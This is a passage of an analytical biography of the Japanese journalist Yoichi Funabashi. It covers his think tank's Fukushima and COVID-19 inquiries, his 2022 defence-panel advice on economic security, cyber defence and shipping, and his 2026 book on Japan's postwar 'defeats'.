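On the night of 14–15 March 2011, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned senior politicians about withdrawing workers from the plant. Kan understood that the company wanted to pull everyone out and refused. Later on 15 March, the government set up a joint headquarters with TEPCO in the company's offices. TEPCO said it had intended only a partial withdrawal. If Kan was right about the company's plan, he may have prevented a much worse disaster.

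Parliament's commission found it hard to believe that Kan had stopped a total withdrawal. It attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, which it blamed mainly on Shimizu's failure to say clearly what he meant. RJIF's commission left the question open but doubted the company's version, because it was so unusual for Shimizu to call leading politicians at that hour. It also regarded Kan's refusal as a turning point, because it led to the joint headquarters.

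The difference partly reflects whom each commission could question. Parliament's inquiry could ask the legislature to use its investigative powers to obtain evidence, and it heard witnesses who had held key positions at TEPCO and in the government. RJIF had Kan's account but not Shimizu's. The late-night calls are also weak evidence of what Shimizu wanted, because a company president with failing reactors might have called ministers at any hour about a partial withdrawal too. Even after questioning people at the plant, including Yoshida, the cabinet inquiry could not determine whether Shimizu had meant a partial or a complete withdrawal.

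Yoshida's testimony to the cabinet inquiry was confidential until 2014. That May the Asahi, which had obtained a copy, reported that about 90 per cent of the workers had defied his orders on 15 March by leaving for TEPCO's other nuclear plant in Fukushima. The government published the testimony in September, and the newspaper retracted its article the same day. This is the "foiled foray" in the title of Fackler's article on the Asahi, and it happened well after Funabashi had left the newspaper. Yoshida had told investigators that he never considered abandoning the plant and intended to keep the staff needed to control the reactors. He had expected the others to shelter closer to the plant, but on reflection thought they had been right to go to the second one.

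The testimony greatly strengthens the case that nobody at the plant was preparing to abandon it. It is weaker evidence of what Shimizu, the company's president, had meant to tell ministers in Tokyo, because Yoshida could not testify to that. Kan may therefore have been wrong about the company's plans and still have had reason to act on what he heard. RJIF later published its own study, *Anatomy of the Yoshida Testimony*.

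### Funabashi's own account

Funabashi also wrote about the accident under his own name. His book *Countdown to Meltdown* won the Oya Soichi Nonfiction Award in 2013, and Brookings Institution Press published his English account, *Meltdown: Inside the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, in 2021. The commission was not responsible for either book, so neither carries the commission's authority.

Funabashi directed the inquiry and wrote the books, so they corroborate each other less well than two unrelated investigations would. The same problem arises with *Fukushima* (Funabashi and Dickson, 2023), which argues that there were several glaring warning signs before the disaster. Its references, printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), include *Meltdown* and two reports from Funabashi's think tank, but also the cabinet inquiry's final report.

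### The COVID-19 inquiry, 2020

RJIF went on to study other possible crises. Its 2014 book *Japan in Peril?* included a chapter by the medical scholar Mitsuyoshi Urashima about a hypothetical pandemic in which hospitals ran short of doctors and ventilators. In July 2017 the foundation expanded into API, with Funabashi as chairman, and three years later API investigated the COVID-19 pandemic.

API launched the COVID-19 inquiry on 30 July 2020 and finished it in ten weeks. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi, chairman of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings, led a commission of four, with a working group of 19 specialists. Funabashi was again programme director, and at least one member of the working group, the lawyer Akihisa Shiozaki, had also worked on the Fukushima inquiry. The team interviewed 84 officials and experts in 102 sessions, according to Asia Pacific Initiative (2021). Koiwai (小岩井, 2020), in *日本の弱点露呈*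 ("Japan's weaknesses exposed"), gives the figures as 83 people and 101 sessions.

This time the most important witnesses cooperated, including Shinzo Abe, who was prime minister during the first wave, and Yoshihide Suga, his chief cabinet secretary, who succeeded him in September. Kobayashi handed the report to Suga on 8 October. As in Funabashi's books, the officials who talked could present their own side.

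The commission found no plan behind the "Japan model" that Abe had credited with controlling the virus without a compulsory lockdown. Asia Pacific Initiative's *The Independent Investigation Commission on the Japanese Government's Response to COVID-19* (2021) describes a series of improvised decisions by officials with limited resources. One senior member of Abe's staff admitted that the measures were makeshift but "turned out to be all right in the end".

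The commission reported that Japan had about 8 COVID-19 deaths per million people, the lowest rate in the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies but the third highest of 25 countries in East Asia and the Pacific. Japan's economy shrank less than any other in the G7 between April and June. The commission warned against attributing the low death rate to public obedience alone, because people in Japan had changed their behaviour less than people in G7 countries with lockdowns.

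The interviews were most useful on the conflicts between Abe's office and its scientific advisers. In late February the advisers thought closing every school would not help against the virus, but Abe asked schools to close because the public was growing anxious. In May his office pressed the advisers to loosen their criteria for ending the state of emergency. The health ministry, fearing a panic over tests, once asked the advisers to delete a reference to infection by people without symptoms. The commission did not always side with the scientists, accepting that calming the public was a legitimate aim in a crisis and that politicians had to take responsibility for balancing it against scientific advice.

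It was more critical of Japan's preparation. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, a government review had recommended more testing capacity and more staff for public health centres. Officials shelved the proposals, and the centres lost staff. In early February 2020 Japan could process only about 300 tests a day, so the ministry restricted them to people at high risk of serious illness. Doctors were still reporting cases by fax. Funabashi told reporters that this resembled Fukushima, where people had also known what the problem was but lacked the will to prepare for it.

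Commission members added sharper criticisms of the government at the press conference. Hiroko Ota, a former economic policy minister, said the office created after the 2009 pandemic had failed to do its job. Hiroshi Kasanuki, a former president of Tokyo Women's Medical University, regretted that the advisers' meetings had no proper minutes. The Japan Times (2021) carried a favourable summary that called the response neither a failure nor a success and referred readers to API's website.

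The report's main limitation is that it covers only the first wave. Japan was in its third by the time the English edition appeared. The commission began its conclusions by stating that "the outcome is all that matters in crisis management", but then argued at length that a good outcome achieved by improvisation might not happen again. The second argument is better, and it means that the first wave's low death toll was poor evidence that the government's methods were sound.

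### The merger and independence

On 1 July 2022 API merged with the International House of Japan, which was founded in 1952. The merged body kept the International House name and took on API's rights and obligations, while API became its brand for policy research. Funabashi explained in the merger announcement that nothing starts without personal initiative but "nothing will last long without an institution" (Asia Pacific Initiative, 2022). This was a practical concern, because API had depended heavily on him.

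On the day of the merger, the International House opened the Institute of Geoeconomics to study how states use economic means for strategic ends. International House of Japan's *Establishment of the "Institute of Geoeconomics (IOG)"* (2022) named the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki as the institute's director. Suzuki had analysed the origins of the safety myth for the original Fukushima inquiry.

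The Institute of Geoeconomics has a different relationship with power from the one RJIF claimed in 2011. It says it wants to "deepen connectivity between bureaucrats, politicians, and businesses". That is a reasonable aim for research on economic security, since companies know their own supply chains and officials make the rules. But an organisation that needs officials and executives to attend its meetings has more to lose by investigating them. A rule against donations from the subject of an inquiry does not solve this problem, because access can matter as much as money. There is no evidence that the need for access has softened any particular finding. Publishing donors' names and the terms on which witnesses agreed to speak would help readers judge.

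### Limits and influence

Private inquiries can reopen a subject whenever they like, which is an advantage over official ones. API began a ten-year review of Fukushima in 2019, with Suzuki as chairman. Funabashi (2021), in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, quotes Shuya Nomura, a member of parliament's commission, who said he envied the private team because his own group would need legal authority to meet again. But private investigators can establish only what willing witnesses remember and what published documents contain. They cannot force a reluctant company to explain itself, as TEPCO's refusal in 2011 showed.

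The effect of RJIF's recommendations is hard to isolate. Its commission called for an independent nuclear regulator with permanent specialist staff, and Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The cabinet's and parliament's inquiries had proposed much the same thing, so RJIF deserves at most a share of the credit. Two of its more distinctive proposals were a disaster agency like America's Federal Emergency Management Agency and a scientific body to advise the prime minister. In 2013, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the government seemed unlikely to create the disaster agency. The commission did have a voice in the government's review, because Kitazawa gained a place on the official committee that followed up the inquiries' proposals.

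The ten-year review found that even the successful reform had gone partly wrong. According to Koiwai (小岩井, 2021), in *最悪事態への備えまだ不十分* ("Preparation for the worst is still inadequate"), its main criticism was that a new safety myth had formed. To avoid capture by the industry, the new regulator had cut itself off from the companies and set them "homework", a list of requirements that it called the strictest in the world. Companies that completed the list treated their plants as safe, although the regulator might have overlooked something. Suzuki's team wanted the regulator to set goals and let companies work out how to meet them, with both sides constantly looking for improvements.

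This is a serious criticism of a reform that RJIF had supported, and the reviewers deserve credit for making it. Their remedy, closer discussion between companies and regulators, carries a risk because the old collusion had worked the same way. The team also found that Japan still had no clear plan for an accident beyond a company's control, when plant workers and soldiers might have to risk their lives. It asked the government to decide in advance how to reward and compensate them.

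On COVID-19, API had urged the government to review how it used scientific advisers, budget separately for rare disasters and create a reserve of emergency health workers. The government opened an expert review of its whole response in May 2022, 19 months after receiving API's report. The review's chairman, the physician Ryozo Nagai, reached a judgement similar to API's in an opinion paper submitted that month. He attributed Japan's apparent success largely to front-line workers and the public's attention to hygiene, and noted complaints that there was too little testing and that a system based on requests made quick decisions difficult. Nagai had two more years of the pandemic to draw on, so he could have reached these conclusions without API's help.

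## Government advice and arguments on economic security

Funabashi began advising governments while he was the Asahi's chief diplomatic correspondent. He sat on the Prime Minister's Commission on Japan's Goals in the 21st Century from April 1999 to January 2000, and on the commission on foreign ministry reform from March 2002 to March 2003. The dates come from SourceWatch, a wiki that copied them from one of his older biographies.

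His government work became more varied after he left the newspaper. An undated profile from the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy lists a committee on reforming TEPCO, another on the future of Japan's foreign aid agency, and a Cabinet Office project on disasters. The TEPCO committee is surprising because the company's executives had refused to talk to his think tank's inquiry.

The best documented of these appointments was to the Advisory Panel to Comprehensively Discuss Defense Capabilities as National Strength, which met four times between 30 September and 21 November 2022. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes, a deputy chief cabinet secretary told the first session that Japan had to combine all its strengths, including its economy. He asked members to discuss research, civilian cooperation with the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) and public finances as well as weapons.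 That session lasted only 50 minutes, which left members little time to develop an argument aloud, but Funabashi submitted a written statement to each session.

The International House of Japan has published all four statements, so readers can compare Funabashi's advice with what he writes elsewhere. This partly answers the objection to journalists advising governments. He also had an institutional interest in the subject. The International House had opened its Institute of Geoeconomics that July, and he recommended that the government do more on economic security and bring in private experts. Nothing suggests that this interest shaped his advice, which matches what he had argued for years.

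### Command, cyber defence and money

In *Advisory Panel to Comprehensively Discuss Defense Capabilities as National Strength*, his statement to the panel's first session, Funabashi (2022) started from deterrence. He advised judging China, North Korea and Russia by their capabilities, because dictatorships make policy in secret and their intentions are hard to read. He argued that Japan therefore needed forces that could fight and keep fighting, and that its neighbours had to know this. He did not discuss the difficulty that, if China judges Japan in the same way, it will treat a Japanese build-up as a threat whatever Tokyo says about its purpose.

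Funabashi considered the most urgent task to be creating a permanent joint command, a single headquarters for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace operations. Japan set one up in March 2025. He was one of several advisers, and it is unclear from his statements how much he contributed to its creation.

He also wanted a "cyber tsar" who would report directly to the prime minister. He reasoned that cyberspace has no settled rules and that deterrence works poorly there. In his view, defending a network requires the ability to attack, which requires intelligence, including constant monitoring of data flows. He concluded that Japan had to remove its legal limits on cyber intelligence and cyber attacks. The argument is coherent, but he proposed no safeguards for the people whose data the government would monitor.

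Funabashi discussed funding in every statement. He warned the government not to divide a larger budget among the three services by habit, and called for "scrap and build", which meant cutting old programmes to pay for new ones. At the second session he said that a country cannot sustain defences greater than its national strength. He still argued that Japan should exceed that limit for a time, without saying how long it could do so, because of the danger of a war over Taiwan by the early 2030s.

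At the third session he said the government could combine spending cuts, bonds and tax rises for five years but would then need a permanent source of revenue, and he suggested considering a higher income tax. Few advisers volunteer to propose that, and it made the rest of his programme more credible.

The fourth statement, Funabashi's *Advisory Panel to Comprehensively Discuss Defense Capabilities as National Strength (Fourth Session)* (2022), makes one proposal, which is to amend the law to add the finance minister to the core of Japan's National Security Council. The four core members are the prime minister, the foreign and defence ministers, and the chief cabinet secretary. Funabashi thought the change would force other ministries to set priorities instead of handing over a "shopping list", and would make the finance ministry share responsibility for strategy instead of only vetting requests.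 A finance minister could also use the seat to block spending. Funabashi's answer was that the ministry would have to change its mission and culture, which is much harder than amending a law.

In April 2026 the government of Sanae Takaichi convened a new panel on national strength and security. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of its first meeting lists Kazuto Suzuki of the Institute of Geoeconomics among the experts, but not Funabashi. It also lists Toshikazu Yamaguchi, a senior Yomiuri executive, so newspaper people still advise Japanese governments on defence. Takaichi attended with the chief cabinet secretary and the foreign, defence and finance ministers. Funabashi had wanted the holders of these five posts at the core of the National Security Council, which is separate from the panel.

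### Economic security

*Advisory Panel to Comprehensively Discuss Defense Capabilities as National Strength (Second Session)* (2022), the second of the four statements, deals most fully with economic security. Funabashi wrote that governments had traditionally aimed for full employment and stable prices, and left companies to supply what people needed. But companies respond badly to risks whose likelihood nobody can calculate, such as a rival country cutting off a vital material. He therefore wanted economic security to become a third aim of macroeconomic policy.

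Funabashi proposed putting economic security on the agendas of the government's main economic council and the National Security Council. He also proposed that the government publish an economic security strategy and create a full department for the subject in the National Security Secretariat. The department would cover energy, shipping lanes, strategic technologies, infrastructure finance and international technical standards.

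Economic security has no measure comparable to the unemployment or inflation rate, which weakens the proposal. Funabashi himself says the risks cannot be quantified, so a government could not easily tell when it had spent enough, and any company seeking subsidies could claim to be strategic. The government had already chosen eleven kinds of goods to support in 2022, including antimicrobial drugs, batteries, ship equipment and cloud computing.

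Funabashi's best evidence came from the pandemic. Ken Ishii, a scientist at the University of Tokyo, had worked on an mRNA vaccine since about 2015, but the project ended because the government provided no money for clinical trials. A Japanese company had also developed a fully automated machine for COVID-19 tests. France bought it around March 2020, when Japan was badly short of testing capacity, but Japan's health ministry did not approve insurance cover for it until June. Funabashi blamed the ministry's lack of interest in building up an industry. Both cases support his view that research adds to national power only when a country can get the results into everyday use. The vaccine is less certain evidence than the machine, because many vaccines fail in trials.

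Most of his advice on technology concerned semiconductors. Japan still made essential parts and materials for the world's chip industry, but he called it "a backward country" in advanced logic chips, which do the computing. He thought the next generation, beyond 2 nanometres, might be Japan's last chance to recover. He wanted the government to support private companies with capital, technology development and mass production so that Japan could design and make such chips in the late 2020s.

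He also wanted to do this with the United States. The two governments had agreed in May 2022 to set up a joint task force on next-generation chips, and Funabashi linked this work to Article II of their security treaty, which encourages economic collaboration. Their existing economic talks were between Japan's foreign and industry ministries and the US State and Commerce departments. He proposed adding both countries' defence departments, as the most important users of the chips.

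Artificial intelligence is a small part of this argument. Funabashi listed it with semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology as a strategic technology that Japan should protect and develop. He also named it as one of the fields in which China was tightening state control over data, talent and investment. He valued next-generation chips partly because AI would run on them.

### Ships and Okinawa

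In his third statement, *Advisory Panel to Comprehensively Discuss Defense Capabilities as National Strength (Third Session)* (2022), Funabashi argued that a country cannot be safe unless it protects its people, and took merchant shipping as his main example. More than 99 per cent of Japan's trade by weight travels by sea, and foreigners make up about 96 per cent of the sailors in its merchant fleet. During the Pacific War Japan forced private shipping companies to carry troops and did little to protect them. Forty-three per cent of Japan's civilian sailors died in the war, compared with 20 per cent of its army and 16 per cent of its navy.

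He thought Japan risked repeating the mistake. In a war over Taiwan, ships bound for the Middle East and Europe would have to take longer and more dangerous routes, but the government had not decided whether the navy or the coast guard would escort them. The two had never held a joint exercise for such an emergency. The law allows the defence minister to take command of the coast guard if the cabinet issues an order setting out how, but no cabinet had issued one. Funabashi called this "the height of political and administrative inaction". He also wanted to rebuild the shipbuilding industry, because Japan depended on South Korea and China for new liquefied natural gas carriers.

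These are the most practical pages in the four statements. They identify specific gaps that a government could close without first settling on a grand strategy, and the wartime death rates are a better argument for closing them than any general appeal to resilience.

He was less convincing on Okinawa, a subject he had covered in *Alliance Adrift*. He called the concentration of American bases there the "Achilles's heel" of Japan's defence, because it places an excessive burden on Okinawans and leaves them seeing national security differently from other Japanese. He proposed that American and Japanese forces share bases. This might allow some sites to close, but his examples included joint use of ammunition storage at Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa, and American use of Japanese facilities elsewhere in the southwestern islands. Those steps would strengthen deterrence but also give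 an enemy more reason to attack the islands. Funabashi said that Okinawans had to accept the plan, but he did not say what the government should do if they refused. He also asked for a full review of the plan to move the Futenma air base to Henoko, another site on Okinawa, which was a fairly bold request from a government adviser because the relocation was official policy.

### Present posts and columns

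As of October 2025, Funabashi was the International House's Distinguished Journalist-in-Residence and chaired its Global Council. He was also on the advisory council of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Newsweek Japan dates his connection with the institute to 2019.

He kept writing columns after 2010. He wrote a series called "New World Geopolitics" for the monthly magazine *Bungeishunju*, and The Japan Times ran one instalment in English in July 2014 as "Cost of passive power struggles", according to Asia Pacific Initiative (2014). The Krach Institute's profile also lists him as a contributor to the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post*.

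### From geopolitics to geoeconomics

The *Gaiko* essay on geopolitical intelligence dates from the same period, when Funabashi was running RJIF. Besides warning about Korea, Taiwan and sea lanes, he predicted that American dominance would weaken and regional powers would gain more freedom of action, which would make the size of a country's population matter more. He ended by arguing that any country seeking to dominate the Asia-Pacific would gain a great deal by either subduing Japan or befriending it, and that Japan could become a pawn without a firm strategy and careful diplomacy.

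At Stanford in May 2016, he was more worried about the United States. He said Asian leaders were "deeply concerned" about whether the next president would stay committed to the region, according to Shorenstein APARC. He also hoped that a possible visit by President Obama to Hiroshima would not backfire. He thought it might lead people to expect a Japanese prime minister to visit Pearl Harbor and Japanese leaders to visit the site of the Nanjing Massacre. Obama went to Hiroshima that month, and Prime Minister Abe went to Pearl Harbor in December.

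In 2020 Funabashi and the American scholar G. John Ikenberry published an edited book, *The Crisis of Liberal Internationalism*. By the time of the defence panel he expected economic rivalry between states to last for decades, and he explained why in his second statement. He argued that American politics had turned inward, so the United States would no longer fully maintain the open order it had built. China and Russia were pulling Eurasia towards spheres of influence, and China was using its markets to put pressure on other countries. The move away from fossil fuels would start a struggle over minerals and energy. As the American and Chinese economies separated, companies would hold larger reserves and buy more from friendly countries.

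The list is persuasive as a description of 2022 but less convincing as a 30-year forecast, because several of the causes depend on decisions that later governments could reverse. Funabashi also did not say what would change his mind.

### *Sengo Haisen* (2026)

In his book *Sengo Haisen* (戦後敗戦, "Postwar Defeat"), Funabashi uses the Japanese word for the defeat of 1945 to describe the decades that followed. He argues that Japan kept losing, in seven national crises that help to explain its present weakness. They include the oil crisis, the Plaza Accord, semiconductors, the internet and the Fukushima accident. In a video interview with Newsweek Japan, he ranks semiconductors as the biggest defeat.

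One cause he identifies is *mubyu shugi*, or "infallibility", the assumption that the people in charge do not make mistakes. Officials who hold it cannot plan for failure, because planning for it would mean admitting that it is possible. The "safety myth" described by RJIF's inquiry into Fukushima was a belief of this kind.

The internet fits this argument less well. In an interview for Newsweek Japan's *米中G2時代、日本はどう生き残るか* ("How will Japan survive in the age of a US–China G2?"), Funabashi attributed Japan's defeat in internet business largely to globalisation. An internet business becomes more valuable as its network grows, so after the Cold War companies competed for two markets, the 1.5 billion people in the English-speaking world and the 1.4 billion in China. Japanese companies could not build businesses for a world market, and a more modest official would not have changed the size of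 those markets.

The book also covers domestic causes, including the Livedoor and Winny cases, in which prosecutors charged the head of an internet company and the inventor of a file-sharing program. The magazine's title for the second video, *【米中G2時代と日本の生存戦略】船橋洋一が語る日本「失敗の本質」*, goes on to list a lack of marketing and finance as a cause. These explanations can all be true, but together they make it harder to believe that seven such different crises had one essential cause.

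His remedy is a *kokumin anzen hosho kokka* (国民安全保障国家), a state organised to protect its people. He had proposed much the same idea in his first statement to the defence panel, where the English version translates the term as "national security state". That is misleading, because the English phrase usually suggests a large military and secret agencies, while *kokumin* means the people of a country. Funabashi meant protection from nuclear accidents, pandemics, climate change, data theft and disinformation as well as from attack. Citizens would regard national defence as their own responsibility and pay for it, under a new "social contract" on rights and duties in an emergency.

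The proposal depends on those rights and duties, but he did not specify them. Japan relied on requests during the first wave of COVID-19. A state that could give orders might act faster, but citizens would want to know who could declare an emergency, for how long, and who could overrule it. His think tank had shown how hard such questions are in its ten-year review of Fukushima, when it asked who would have to risk their lives at a failing reactor.

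Funabashi expects the alliance with the United States to become more transactional, with the two sides bargaining over each issue. He told Newsweek Japan that Japanese diplomacy has to make Americans feel that the two countries still need each other, so that the United States stays committed to the western Pacific. The magazine's subheading asks whether Japan can rebuild its technology and industry and become irreplaceable to both the United States and China. Becoming irreplaceable resembles the "strategic indispensability" of his 2022 statement, which in practice means making things that other countries cannot do without. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and the second video covers the hopes for Rapidus, a state-backed company set up to make them.

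Japan would struggle to become indispensable to both the United States and China. In 2022 Funabashi wanted Japan to develop chips jointly with the United States and to involve the two countries' defence departments. A closer partnership would give China more reason to find other suppliers, and Washington would expect more say over what Japan sells to China. Japan has a better chance with the parts and materials it already makes well, since the United States and China both buy them now.

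In its introduction to the second video, Newsweek Japan also groups AI with the internet and chips as core fields in which Japan failed to take the lead.

One of the friends who objected to the book told Funabashi that it was hard to think of the postwar years as a defeat, because they had been good times. He replied that the losses began at a certain stage after the war, and that Japan would keep losing unless it recognised them. He complained that the Japanese media's coverage of the 80th anniversary of the war's end, in 2025, dealt almost entirely with the years before 1945. He wanted a cool assessment of Japan's record since then, and said that its economy, energy, public finances, technology, education and diplomacy were all now in serious trouble.

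With this answer, Funabashi concedes much of the objection, because if the defeats began only at a certain stage, the earlier decades could have been as good as his friends remember. The oil crisis is an awkward starting point, since Japan's chip and car makers were still gaining on their American rivals years afterwards. The Plaza Accord is also an awkward example of defeat, because in *Managing the Dollar* Funabashi had described Japanese officials as willing partners who saw an opportunity in it. A historian who chose seven successes from the same 80 years could tell a very different story. Funabashi's case is strongest for semiconductors, where Japan once led the world and lost its position to foreign competitors.
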